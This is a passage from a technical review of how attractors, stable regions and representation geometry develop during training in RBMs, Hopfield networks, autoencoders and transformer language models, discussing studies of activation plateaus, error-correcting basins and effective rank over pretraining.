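A gradual change can look sudden in a single plot, so Bachtis and colleagues also tested whether the first split becomes sharper in larger systems. They resized the data to different numbers of visible units and measured the *susceptibility*, which is the number of units times the variance of $m$ across generated examples. At a true phase transition, the susceptibility grows without limit as the system grows. The peaks were higher in larger RBMs, and the curves for different sizes matched after the rescaling predicted by the theory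 of magnets. These results are strong evidence that the first split is a phase transition. For the digits, later components also had peaks at singular values near 4, but the effect of size was tested only for the first.

The RBM's directions matched the principal components of the genetic data for only part of training. They later diverged from those components as the RBM learned better ways to encode the data, so the variance of the data explains the first splits better than it explains the final arrangement.

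Bachtis and colleagues did not count fixed points in these experiments, and the number can grow faster than the number of learned components. In the two-pattern case, two components gave four attractors. If ten components could each take either sign independently, there would be 1,024. Some combinations may resemble no training example (researchers call these fixed points *spurious*), so more attractors don't always mean more useful distinctions. Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2018), in *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Related Learning Dynamics*, found that RBMs trained on real data do combine components in this way, but that the components interact once they have grown, so they grow independently only early in training.

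Decelle, Rosset and Seoane used the sequence of splits to arrange data in family trees, in which two examples are more closely related the later a split separates them.

### Memories that split in a Hopfield network

An RBM with Gaussian hidden units is equivalent to a *Hopfield network*, an older model of memory in which each stored pattern is ideally an attractor. Given a damaged pattern, the network moves towards the nearest stored one. Krotov and Hopfield later generalized the model and adapted it to classify images. In *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023) studied how this classifier's memories develop during training.

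The classifier has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a weight vector $M_\mu$, called a memory, which has as many numbers as the image has pixels and can be displayed as a picture. The score of an image $x$ for digit $d$ is

$$c_d = \tanh\Big[\sum_\mu \ell_{d\mu}\,F\!\left(\frac{M_\mu\cdot x}{T}\right)\Big],$$

where $F(z)$ is $z^n$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise, $\ell_{d\mu}$ links the memory to the digit and $T$ is a temperature. Training adjusts both the memories and the links.

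The exponent $n$ determines how strongly the best match dominates. If an image has a match of 0.9 with one memory and 0.8 with another, the first memory's response is 1.4 times the second's when $n$ is 3, and 34 times when $n$ is 30. Networks with a low exponent end up in a *feature regime*, in which each memory mixes pieces of many digits and many memories contribute to each decision. Those with a high exponent end up in a *prototype regime*, in which most memories look like particular digits.

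Boukacem and colleagues trained networks with 100 memories on 200 handwritten digits. With an exponent of 30, all the memories were almost identical at first and soon resembled a 1. By epoch 900 they had changed together into a mixture of digits, typically 1 and 9. They then separated. Some went back to looking like a 1, while the others became a mixture of 4, 7 and 9 and later split again. Memories that would become 3s and 5s stayed identical until about epoch 1,800. Memories for the same digit came to resemble different examples of it only near the end of training.

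The splits happened near saddles of the training process, and their order was largely the same from run to run. The networks usually learned the digits 1, 4 and 9 first, then 7, then 5 and 6, then 3 and 8, and finally 0 and 2.

In a network with an exponent of 3, the memories spread towards almost all digits at about the same time. The network began to recognize some examples of nearly every digit around epoch 370 and gradually recognized more. So it learned to tell digits apart without its memories splitting in stages.

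A simpler experiment with only the digits 1, 4 and 7 confirmed the difference. With the high exponent, the memories for 1 separated first and those for 4 and 7 separated later, while with the low exponent the memories split once, at around epoch 300. Boukacem and colleagues calculated how much each training digit contributed to each memory, so this result does not depend on a two-dimensional plot that may distort distances.

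A higher temperature can stop the process partway. When Boukacem and colleagues used an exponent of 25 and raised the temperature, some memories stayed at the mixtures they normally pass through. Digits disappeared from the trained network in roughly the reverse of the order it normally learns them. The memories for 0 and 2 disappeared first, and at the highest temperatures only those for 1 remained.

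The study shows that distinct memories multiply during training. These memories are weight vectors that the classifier applies once to each image, so the study does not count the attractors that the network would reach if it ran repeatedly.

### Autoencoders that process their own output

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an input into a short vector, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from it. The length of the vector is the size of the *bottleneck*. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, decode a vector $z$, encode the result and repeat:

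$$z_{t+1} = E(D(z_t)).$$

A fixed point of this map is an attractor if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at that point is smaller than 1 in absolute value, because small displacements from the point then shrink.

Training to reconstruct different inputs can create several attractors. Suppose the bottleneck has one dimension and the map returns −1 and 1 unchanged. Its average slope between them must be 1. If training also makes the map contract near each point, its slope must exceed 1 somewhere in between, so the map stretches the space that separates the two basins.

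Fumero and colleagues followed a convolutional autoencoder with a 128-dimensional bottleneck as it learned to reconstruct MNIST digits. At each checkpoint they iterated the autoencoder's map from 5,000 vectors of training images, 5,000 of test images and 5,000 of random noise. They counted two end points as the same attractor if the cosine between them was above 0.99 (an angle below about 8°).

The network had only one attractor at first, and the number then rose. The number reached from training and test images levelled off at about the same time as the test loss, while the number reached from noise took longer to settle. By the end, noise and training images led to similar sets of attractors, which suggests that the attractors reflect what the network has learned and not just the starting inputs.

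Fumero and colleagues also decoded the attractors into images and measured how similar each image was to the closest training image. The similarity was high early in training and fell as the test error fell. They describe this as a change from memorization to generalization. But an autoencoder with one or a few attractors can hardly have stored its training set in them, and the decoded images may just resemble typical digits. Memorization is clearer in autoencoders that have far more capacity than they need for a few training images. Earlier studies found that these networks can store the images themselves as attractors.

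Fumero and colleagues regard the attractors as a dictionary of prototypes. A good dictionary has an entry near every input, and each entry decodes to an image similar to the inputs around it. They tested this on the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using 4,096 attractors reached from noise. Combinations of these attractors reconstructed images from six datasets, including medical and satellite images, more accurately than combinations of the same number of random directions.

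The number of attractors rises during training, whereas in the parity experiment states merged as the network began to generalize. They could merge because many strings needed the same outputs. An autoencoder's target is its input, so two different images always have different targets, and merging them raises the loss.

### From a point to a line to a plane

*Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (Weinmann and Klopotek, July 2026) reported a similar expansion with data from the *Ising model* of magnetism. Each example is a 16-by-16 grid of cells that point up or down, and neighboring cells tend to align. Weinmann and Klopotek trained 972 autoencoders with different settings. At several checkpoints, they fed an autoencoder's output back into it for 20 steps and plotted the bottleneck vectors.

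Before training, every input to one network with a bottleneck of 8 moved immediately to a single point. By step 68, the vectors had spread along one direction, ordered by how many of the cells pointed up. The vectors converged onto a line at step 681, and after step 1,000 they also spread in a second direction. At step 100,000, some of the paths formed loops.

The outputs became more detailed over the same period, with broad distinctions again appearing before narrow ones. The network first produced uniform grids that matched each input's average, then added large patches, and then smaller ones. But as it got better at reconstructing smaller patches, it got slightly worse at reconstructing the overall average, especially when its bottleneck was small.

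Weinmann and Klopotek did not count attractors, and 20 steps may be too few to reach them. The loops could also mean that some inputs move around a cycle and never settle at a point. A list of fixed points would miss such cycles.

### Regularization, bottlenecks and the count

The number of attractors depends on how strongly the map contracts. Weight decay, noise added to the inputs during training and a small bottleneck encourage contraction. Accurate reconstruction discourages it, because the map must leave inputs almost unchanged.

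An autoencoder with the map $\tanh(2z)$ has attractors near −0.96 and 0.96. If stronger regularization reduces the map to $0.4\tanh(2z)$, the slope at zero falls from 2 to 0.8 and zero becomes the only attractor. A single pass still sends the inputs −1 and 1 to −0.39 and 0.39, which are easy to tell apart. An autoencoder can therefore have one attractor while its representations keep many distinctions, because the number of attractors measures how many distinctions survive repeated passes, not how many a readout could find in the bottleneck.

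Counting end points can also overstate the number of attractors. A perfect autoencoder returns every input unchanged, so every input is a fixed point but none is an attractor. If we ran it from 5,000 images, we would find 5,000 end points. A nearly perfect autoencoder can give a similar result because its vectors move very slowly. If each pass reduces the distance to an attractor by 1%, reducing it a hundredfold takes about 460 passes. Some of the rise in the count during training could therefore come from better reconstruction rather than new basins. We could test this by checking the eigenvalues at each end point, or by nudging the vectors to see whether they return.

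Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR with bottlenecks of 2 to 512 dimensions. With 2 to 16 dimensions, the decoded attractors closely resembled training images and the test error was high. Larger bottlenecks gave lower test errors and attractors that varied in more directions. The study does not report how the number of attractors changes with bottleneck size.

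The cosine threshold could also bias comparisons of counts between bottlenecks of different sizes. Cosine ignores length, so two attractors in the same direction count as one, even if they are at different distances from the origin. With a one-dimensional bottleneck, the count could be at most two, one positive attractor and one negative. With two dimensions, it could be at most 44, because each pair must be more than 8.1° apart. With 128 dimensions, the limit is far above the 5,000 starting points, so the count could be higher simply because the bottleneck is larger.

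Depth and learning rate also affect how many attractors a network has. Many of Weinmann and Klopotek's deepest networks, with 16 nonlinear layers on each side of the bottleneck, failed to learn at higher learning rates and produced the same average grid for every input. Because such a network maps every input to the same point, it has only one attractor, however long it has trained.

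## Plateaus and basins in the layers of language models

An ordinary language model has only between 6 and about 100 layers and applies each one once, so it has no attractors in the strict sense. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, therefore argues that terms such as "attractor" need versions that apply to a finite number of steps. One such version is the stable region, a range of activation vectors that the layers turn into almost the same output. The output changes abruptly at the region's edge.

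The models in this section are transformers. Each layer adds something to every token's vector, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately.

### From one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for stable regions by gradually turning one prompt into another. One of their prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very", and its partner ended in "in" instead of "very". They recorded the last token's vector after the first layer for both prompts, which gave two vectors, $A$ and $B$. They then ran the model on the first prompt again, replaced the vector with a mixture of the two, and let the remaining layers process it.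 They did this for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and measured how far the output of the last layer moved:

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A+\alpha(B-A)) - F(A)\rVert,$$

where $F$ stands for the remaining layers. The ratio $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ gives a curve that rises from 0 to 1.

In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the curve was almost flat at first, jumped, and was then almost flat again. It would have been a straight line if the output had changed at a constant rate. The flat stretches are called *activation plateaus*. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the two prompts lie in different stable regions and that the path between them crosses one boundary. The gap between the model's scores for the two prompts' most likely next words ("quiet" and "a") followed a similar curve, so the jump also affected the model's predictions.

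The curve was close to a straight line for two prompts about a dusty book, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues interpret this to mean that similar prompts share a region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. They suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts, which would mean that larger models divide the space more finely.

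Stable regions are much larger than the linear pieces described earlier. On a path that seemed to cross only one region boundary, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B switched sign. So most of the switches that separate linear pieces have little effect on the output.

Janiak and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books through OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. They also ran the pairs through training checkpoints of the two OLMo models. The curves were close to straight lines with random initial weights and became sharper as training progressed. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

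These are the most direct measurements of stable regions over training, but the unrelated pairs create an unnatural situation. The mixture replaced only the last vector of the first prompt and left the other nine tokens unchanged, so at $\alpha = 1$ the model processed a vector from one text in the context of another.

### Sharper boundaries or more regions?

Janiak and colleagues give two possible reasons why the curves become sharper. The boundaries between existing regions may narrow, or the model may develop new regions, so that more pairs have a boundary between them. Only the second would mean that the network divides its representations into more parts.

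Their main measure cannot distinguish between more pairs having a boundary and existing boundaries becoming sharper. They took the steepest slope of each pair's curve and reported the median over all pairs. A straight line has a slope of 1, and a jump that takes up a tenth of the path has a slope of about 10. Suppose that 40% of pairs have such a jump at an early checkpoint, 60% have one at a later checkpoint, and all other curves are straight. The median then rises from 1 to about 10, although no boundary has become sharper. The median could also rise from 2 to 10 if every pair had a boundary from the start and each boundary narrowed to a fifth of its width.

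To see the regions themselves, they drew two-dimensional slices of the residual stream. Each slice is the plane through the vectors of three prompts, which they colored red, green and blue. They colored every other point by how similar its output was to the outputs of the three prompts. In OLMo-7B, the slices showed smooth color gradients before training. As training progressed, areas of solid color appeared and the borders between them sharpened.

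In some slices, existing regions also seem to split. This is the only evidence for new regions, and it is weak, because a slice shows a tiny part of a space with 4,096 dimensions. A region that seems to split may have been two regions all along, which looked connected in the slice only because the border between them was blurred. Janiak and colleagues did not count the regions. They note that directly estimating the number of regions, and how it changes during training, would strengthen their claims.

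Janiak wrote in a later forum comment that, during training, outputs within a region become more similar and regions also split. The title of the workshop version, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute*, mentions only the sharpening, which is better supported than the splitting. No later study appears to have counted the regions at successive checkpoints.

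Counting boundaries would require a rule for what qualifies as one. If researchers counted every jump with a slope above 5, an existing boundary whose slope rose from 4 to 6 would be counted as new. They could reduce this problem by reporting the count for several thresholds or by tracking individual boundaries across checkpoints.

### How the layers build a plateau

In 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim studied how plateaus arise in a trained GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They also moved gradually from one prompt's vector to another's, but along an arc, so that the vectors in between did not become unusually short. They recorded the effect at every later layer instead of only at the end.

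The plateaus formed gradually, as each layer flattened the ends of the curve a little more and steepened the middle. Shinkle and Heimersheim also tried starting at different layers while keeping the number of layers between the mixture and the measurement fixed. They found plateaus wherever they started, though early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones. Janiak and colleagues similarly found a smoother jump in Qwen2-1.5B when they mixed the vectors after layer 7 instead of after layer 1.

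Shinkle and Heimersheim tested which part of the layers was responsible for the plateaus by freezing one part at a time. They replaced its output with its average over all the mixtures, so it could no longer respond to the change from one prompt to the other. Freezing the attention parts made little difference, while freezing the feed-forward parts removed the plateaus completely. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalization, so they don't require this rescaling step.

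The feed-forward parts have larger Jacobians somewhere between the two prompts than near either of them. Each layer's effect can be small because the effects multiply, as in the example of the repeated tanh layer. If every layer stretches small steps in the middle of the path 10% more than steps near the prompts, then after 35 layers the middle steps have been stretched 28 times as much. This calculation does not include the movement of most mixtures out of the middle, as the layers soon push them towards one end or the other. Few mixtures remain near the boundary, which makes the jump even narrower.

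The results resemble the magnification that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found near classifiers' decision boundaries. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that feed-forward units switched on or off more often per unit of distance near the jump, much as linear pieces gathered at boundaries in Humayun and colleagues' experiments. However, Shinkle and Heimersheim studied one fully trained model, mainly through example pairs. Their experiments explain how a finished network produces plateaus, but not how training shapes the feed-forward parts to do so.

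### Why superposition would need error correction

The search for plateaus began with a theory about superposition and the interference it causes between features. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/64, or about 0.016. If 100 features are active, each with strength 1, the reading of an inactive feature will typically be off by about 0.16.

One such error does little harm. But if each layer computes new features from many slightly wrong readings, the errors can grow from layer to layer. A network can prevent this by treating every reading below a threshold, such as 0.5, as zero, which removes the interference and keeps the active features. The threshold would also remove any other small disturbance, which would produce a plateau.

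In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this idea on the smallest version of GPT-2. They turned activation vectors in random directions and measured the change in the predicted probabilities for the next token. They could turn the vector of a real text by about 40° before the predictions changed much. They found no such plateau when they started from a random vector.

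They also reported that the model was more sensitive to a change towards another real activation than to a change in a random direction. Heimersheim later added a note that much of this difference may come from how the random directions were chosen, but did not withdraw the finding of plateaus.

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the mathematical theory behind the prediction, commented that the results are little evidence of whether the theory is right. He argued that two ordinary assumptions, neither of which involves superposition, are enough to explain them. First, the model behaves correctly on real text, and the correct prediction rarely depends on tiny details, so the output must be stable around real activations. Second, the model uses information along particular directions. A random change is nearly perpendicular to all of these, so it has little effect, while a change along one of them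 has a large effect.

Heimersheim agreed that the experiment could not show whether the model uses superposition. But he replied that correct behavior is what the model achieves, not how it becomes insensitive to small changes. The feed-forward experiments have since shown part of how this happens, but they do not settle the disagreement, because a network could have thresholds in its feed-forward parts whether or not it stores more features than dimensions.

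### A test with pure and mixed directions

More specifically, the threshold explanation predicts that a network that corrects errors should tolerate a change that mixes two features better than a change along either feature alone. Suppose that two features are at right angles and that each has a threshold of 0.5. A change along one feature's direction crosses that feature's threshold when its length reaches 0.5. A change that points halfway between the two directions is split equally between them, so its length has to reach about 0.71 before it crosses either threshold.

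Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They model the response to a change $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\Big),$$

where the $f_i$ are feature directions, the weights $w_i$ measure the model's sensitivity to each, and $F$ now stands for an arbitrary function of a single number. The exponent $p$ shows how much the model favors pure directions. If two directions at right angles have the same sensitivity, an equal mixture of them has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a pure change to have the same effect. With $p=2$ the factor is 1, so the model treats the mixture like the pure directions. With separate thresholds, $p$ is infinite and the factor is 1.41, as in the example.

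An exponent of 2 would not be enough for error correction in superposition. The response would then depend only on the squares of the change along a set of perpendicular axes, and a space cannot have more perpendicular axes than dimensions. A model with more features than dimensions therefore could not be specially sensitive to every feature.

The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the activation vector after an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the effect in the second-to-last layer. They did this for two directions and for different mixtures of them. In each case, they took the median response over 30 short texts and recorded the angle at which it passed half of the highest level that both directions could reach on their own.

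They do not know the model's true features, so they used three kinds of candidate directions. The first kind was 33 *contrastive* directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages, each the average difference between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second kind came from a sparse autoencoder, and the third from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The last column of the table shows the extra size that an equal mixture needs, calculated from each mean exponent. For a turned vector, "size" means the sine of the angle.

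| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Extra size for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Average differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | under 1% |

The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The control made from random activations is especially useful because it differs from the contrastive directions only in that its paired texts share no concept.

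The effect is consistent but small. Separate thresholds would require a mixture to be 41% larger than a pure change, but mixtures of the contrastive directions had to be only about 6% larger. These directions may be poor matches for the true features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions that had an overlap of about 0.8 with them. The same measurements would also fit a model that corrects errors only weakly.

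An exponent above 2 doesn't prove that the model uses superposition either. A network with fewer features than dimensions would also have an exponent above 2 if each feature had its own threshold. The test covered only 33 contrastive directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it did not show that the model favors more directions than it has dimensions. In preliminary searches, directions chosen only for their high exponents did not otherwise behave like features. The experiment suggests that Chan's simpler explanation is incomplete, because reading features linearly would not by itself favor pure directions over mixtures, but it doesn't establish the theory he was questioning.

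Janiak and colleagues found plateaus in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found them in Gemma-2-9B, which raises doubts about that exception. The results may differ because of the methods used, since a straight path between two vectors passes through shorter vectors, while rotating a vector preserves its length. The two groups may also have used different Gemma models.

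### Basins around natural activations

A plateau around a single activation does not show whether other activations have plateaus of their own. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied the space between activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved a vector around a circle centered on the origin, so its length stayed the same. If $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ its direction and $u$ a perpendicular direction, the circle is

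$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x\rVert\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta).$$

Finlayson and colleagues sent every point on the circle through one or more layers and measured how fast the output moved as $\theta$ changed. The layers compress the space where the output moves slowly compared with nearby points, and stretch it where the output moves quickly. They call the slow regions attracting basins.

They compared the activations of natural text with two kinds of artificial vectors. The *Gaussian* controls were random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations. They made the *shuffled* controls by randomly exchanging each coordinate among natural activations, which preserves each coordinate's mean and variance but destroys the relationships between coordinates.

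Natural and artificial vectors differed in speed along circles drawn through two activations and sent through several layers. Between two natural activations, the speed rose to a peak, which the paper calls a velocity barrier. Two artificial vectors usually shared a single basin without a barrier. Neither the speed around a single activation nor the speed profiles for a single layer separated the two kinds of vector.

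They then drew 128 new pairs of natural activations and tested how well barrier height separated natural pairs from artificial ones. The table gives the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random artificial pair, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 would mean that barrier height separates the two no better than chance.

| Model | Natural against Gaussian | Natural against shuffled |
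|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

These scores suggest a lower limit on the number of basins. Pairs in the same basin have a barrier of zero, so they can at best tie with an artificial pair. A score of 0.996 is therefore possible only if at most one of the 128 natural pairs in OLMo shared a basin. If the model had ten equally common basins, about 13 pairs should have shared one. The result suggests dozens of basins or more. The limit is rough because it treats even a very low barrier as a boundary, and because two activations with a barrier on the circle between them may be connected by another path without a barrier.

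Gaussian vectors have the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so the barriers must depend on finer properties of natural activations. Consistent with this, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, had earlier found that artificial activations built by combining features from a sparse autoencoder did not have plateaus like those around real activations.

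The number of basins researchers find also depends on the directions they examine. Finlayson and colleagues mapped activations from English, Chinese and Greek texts, with one axis running from English towards Chinese and the other from English towards Greek. Each map showed three basins, one per language, and the English basin was the largest. In these directions a whole language seems to form one basin, whereas two random activations nearly always lie in different basins. This could mean that small basins lie within larger ones, but they did not test this, and the maps cover only two texts per language.

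They studied only finished models. Random initial weights contain no information about natural text, so training presumably creates the barriers. Researchers could find out whether the basins multiply during training by applying the same method to checkpoints, which are publicly available for the OLMo family.

### Do displaced activations return?

An attractor would also pull displaced points back, and Finlayson and colleagues report one sign of this in language models. A natural activation usually becomes slightly longer at each layer, while many artificial ones shrink. When the researchers inserted artificial vectors into Llama and followed them through later layers, the vectors' rate of change in length gradually approached the natural rate. They interpret this as movement towards more natural parts of the space. Dilution could also contribute, because each layer adds its output to the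 vector and the artificial part becomes a smaller share of the total.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, moved activations much further. They calculated the two principal components that best describe how activations change across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, replaced an activation with points from a grid in this plane, and followed the path through the remaining layers. The paths tended to return towards the original one after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from it after replacements at layer 0 or layer 31. The result at layer 31 is unsurprising, since the model has only 32 layers and almost no opportunity for correction remains.

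Their summary places the attractor-like behavior in the "lower layers", although recovery was best in the middle of the network. They used a single prompt for these tests, and a grid point keeps only two coordinates of the original activation, so a return in those coordinates does not show that the model recovered anything else about the prompt. If points from all over the grid move towards the same path, the experiment is also better evidence for a common course through the layers than for separate basins for different inputs.

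There is better evidence that layers correct each other in some way and that this develops during training. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighboring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream. The pattern appeared in five of seven major families of open models, for nearly all tokens, and emerged during pretraining. But the layers are correcting what they themselves add, so this may not be the mechanism that protects activations from outside disturbances.

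Farid's measurements make it doubtful that the layers attract nearby points in the ordinary sense. In Pythia models, training made each layer stretch small disturbances more. The directions that consecutive layers stretched most also became less aligned, which limits how much the stretching can accumulate. Plateaus are compatible with this stretching because they are flat only relative to their boundaries. If the layers double a small step near a prompt but enlarge a step at the boundary fortyfold, the curve looks flat near the prompt.

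Two inputs on the same plateau may therefore still have different representations. The difference may be small compared with the jump at the boundary but large enough for a linear probe to recover. Researchers could test this by training a probe on inputs from a single region at several checkpoints. If the probe's accuracy stayed the same while the boundaries sharpened, the model would be dividing its outputs more sharply without losing the distinctions inside each region.

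## How language-model representations change over pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Its loss falls almost steadily over hundreds of billions of tokens, but its representations, measured by effective rank, become coarser, then finer, then coarser again. The boundaries of stable regions sharpened throughout training.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

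Li and colleagues ran 15,000 web texts through successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia and recorded the last token's vector in the last layer. They computed the effective rank of these vectors and also measured the spectral decay, which is how quickly the variances fall from the strongest direction to the weakest. The variances roughly follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th largest variance. A larger $\alpha$ means that fewer directions dominate. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, an exact power law gives an effective rank of about 430 if $\alpha$ is 1 and about 5 if $\alpha$ is 2.

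Both measures showed three phases. In the short "warmup" phase, while the learning rate was still rising, the effective rank fell quickly and the model produced repetitive text that ignored the context. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the effective rank grew two- to threefold. In the "compression-seeking" phase, it fell again as variance concentrated in the strongest directions.

The three-phase pattern appeared in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in two sizes of OLMo 2, and in intermediate layers as well as the last one. But there may be more than three phases. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, showed signs of a further expansion and compression late in training, so whether its representations were last expanding or compressing depends on when training stopped.

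In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a smaller model, with 254 million parameters, on about 100 billion tokens and found a similar rise and fall. Their checkpoints were 2,000 steps (about 400 million tokens) apart, so they could have missed a brief collapse at the start. They also compared the model's layers. Early in training, all the layers arranged the same inputs in much the same way. Later, the layers formed distinct blocks, with similar arrangements within a block and different ones across blocks. Measuring only the last layer therefore misses part of the change.

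Cheng and colleagues gave three other models preliminary training on symbolic data. The one that started with formal logical derivations had its variance in fewer directions, yet it averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary model. The task selection favored the symbolically trained models, because it included only tasks on which at least one of them had reached 80%. Even so, the result shows that a model with a low effective rank can still perform well.

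### Phases and abilities

To relate the phases to what the models could do, Li and colleagues first measured how closely Pythia followed the short phrases in its training data. They compared it with an n-gram model that finds the longest ending of a text that also occurs in the training data, then counts which tokens followed it there. On questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, that ending was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases. They correlated the probabilities that the n-gram model and Pythia gave to the target answers.

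This correlation rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ's science questions rose in both longer phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA jumped about when the correlation levelled off, so most of the gain came during the compression. Li and colleagues conclude that the expansion is important for learning short-range statistics and the compression for combining information over longer distances.

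The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is weaker. A trivia question is usually only a sentence or two long, so the jump may just mean that the model had learned more facts. The scoring could also explain why one curve was gradual and the other sudden. SciQ questions have four answer choices, so a slight shift in probabilities can be enough to pick the right one, whereas a free-form answer usually requires several correct tokens in a row. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

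### How rank can fall while distinctions multiply

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a toy model, in which a linear map turns inputs into representations and a linear classifier assigns those representations to classes. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss made the model learn common classes first and made each direction grow in proportion to its current strength, much like a mode in the two-layer linear network.

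During warmup, the toy model separated the common classes. All the directions then grew, which raised the effective rank and made the model more confident about the common classes. The rare classes separated last. The model had fewer dimensions than classes, so it had to place the rare classes along existing directions. It mostly used the strongest one, and the effective rank then fell.

The toy model therefore began to distinguish rare classes during the phase when its effective rank fell. Effective rank can fall without any direction losing variance. For example, if the variances along two directions grow from 1 and 1 to 9 and 3, the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.75.

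In the toy model, the compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions for all of them. With a squared-error loss, the effective rank rose and levelled off without falling. Language models meet both conditions for compression, because some tokens are much more common than others and the vocabulary is far larger than the number of dimensions. But the toy model is linear and its inputs are unrelated to each other, so it shows that these conditions can produce the phases without establishing that they do so in a transformer.

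A real model can still use its weaker directions when its effective rank falls. In the SciQ test described earlier, OLMo 2 answered almost as accurately without its ten strongest directions as with them.

### Changes after pretraining

Developers usually train a pretrained model further to make it a useful assistant. Li and colleagues followed one such model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1, through three stages of this training. The effective rank of its representations rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and during direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for answers that a program can confirm as correct.

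Reinforcement learning also seemed to narrow the range of the model's answers. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more of a set of competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 99% chance in 256. The results suggest that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on some problems but removed rare ways of solving others. This evidence covers only the model's answers, though, and a probe might still have found distinctions in its representations that no longer appeared in the answers.

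The rise in effective rank during fine-tuning may also make a model generalize less well to data unlike its fine-tuning set. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on a set of conversations. Later checkpoints had a lower loss on held-out conversations from that set, but not on conversations from a different set. This experiment can't show that the effective rank was responsible for the difference, because longer pretraining also changes much else about the model.

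### Concepts in the statistics of words

Effective rank measures how many directions a model uses, but not what they distinguish. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) try to predict from the training text which distinctions a model will learn first. They start with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each context (the text before a word). An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise.

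Suppose the training data consist of sentences like "The organism that barks is dog", with four words and six contexts:

| Next word | moves | has roots | barks | flies | bears apples | has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| eagle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| apple | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tulip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zhao and Thrampoulidis subtract each column's average and split the table into modes with a singular value decomposition, which Saxe and colleagues also used. Each mode, which they call a concept, gives every word and context a position on one scale. In this example, the strongest concept, with a singular value of 1.73, separates animals from plants. The other two, each with a singular value of 1, separate dog from eagle and apple from tulip.

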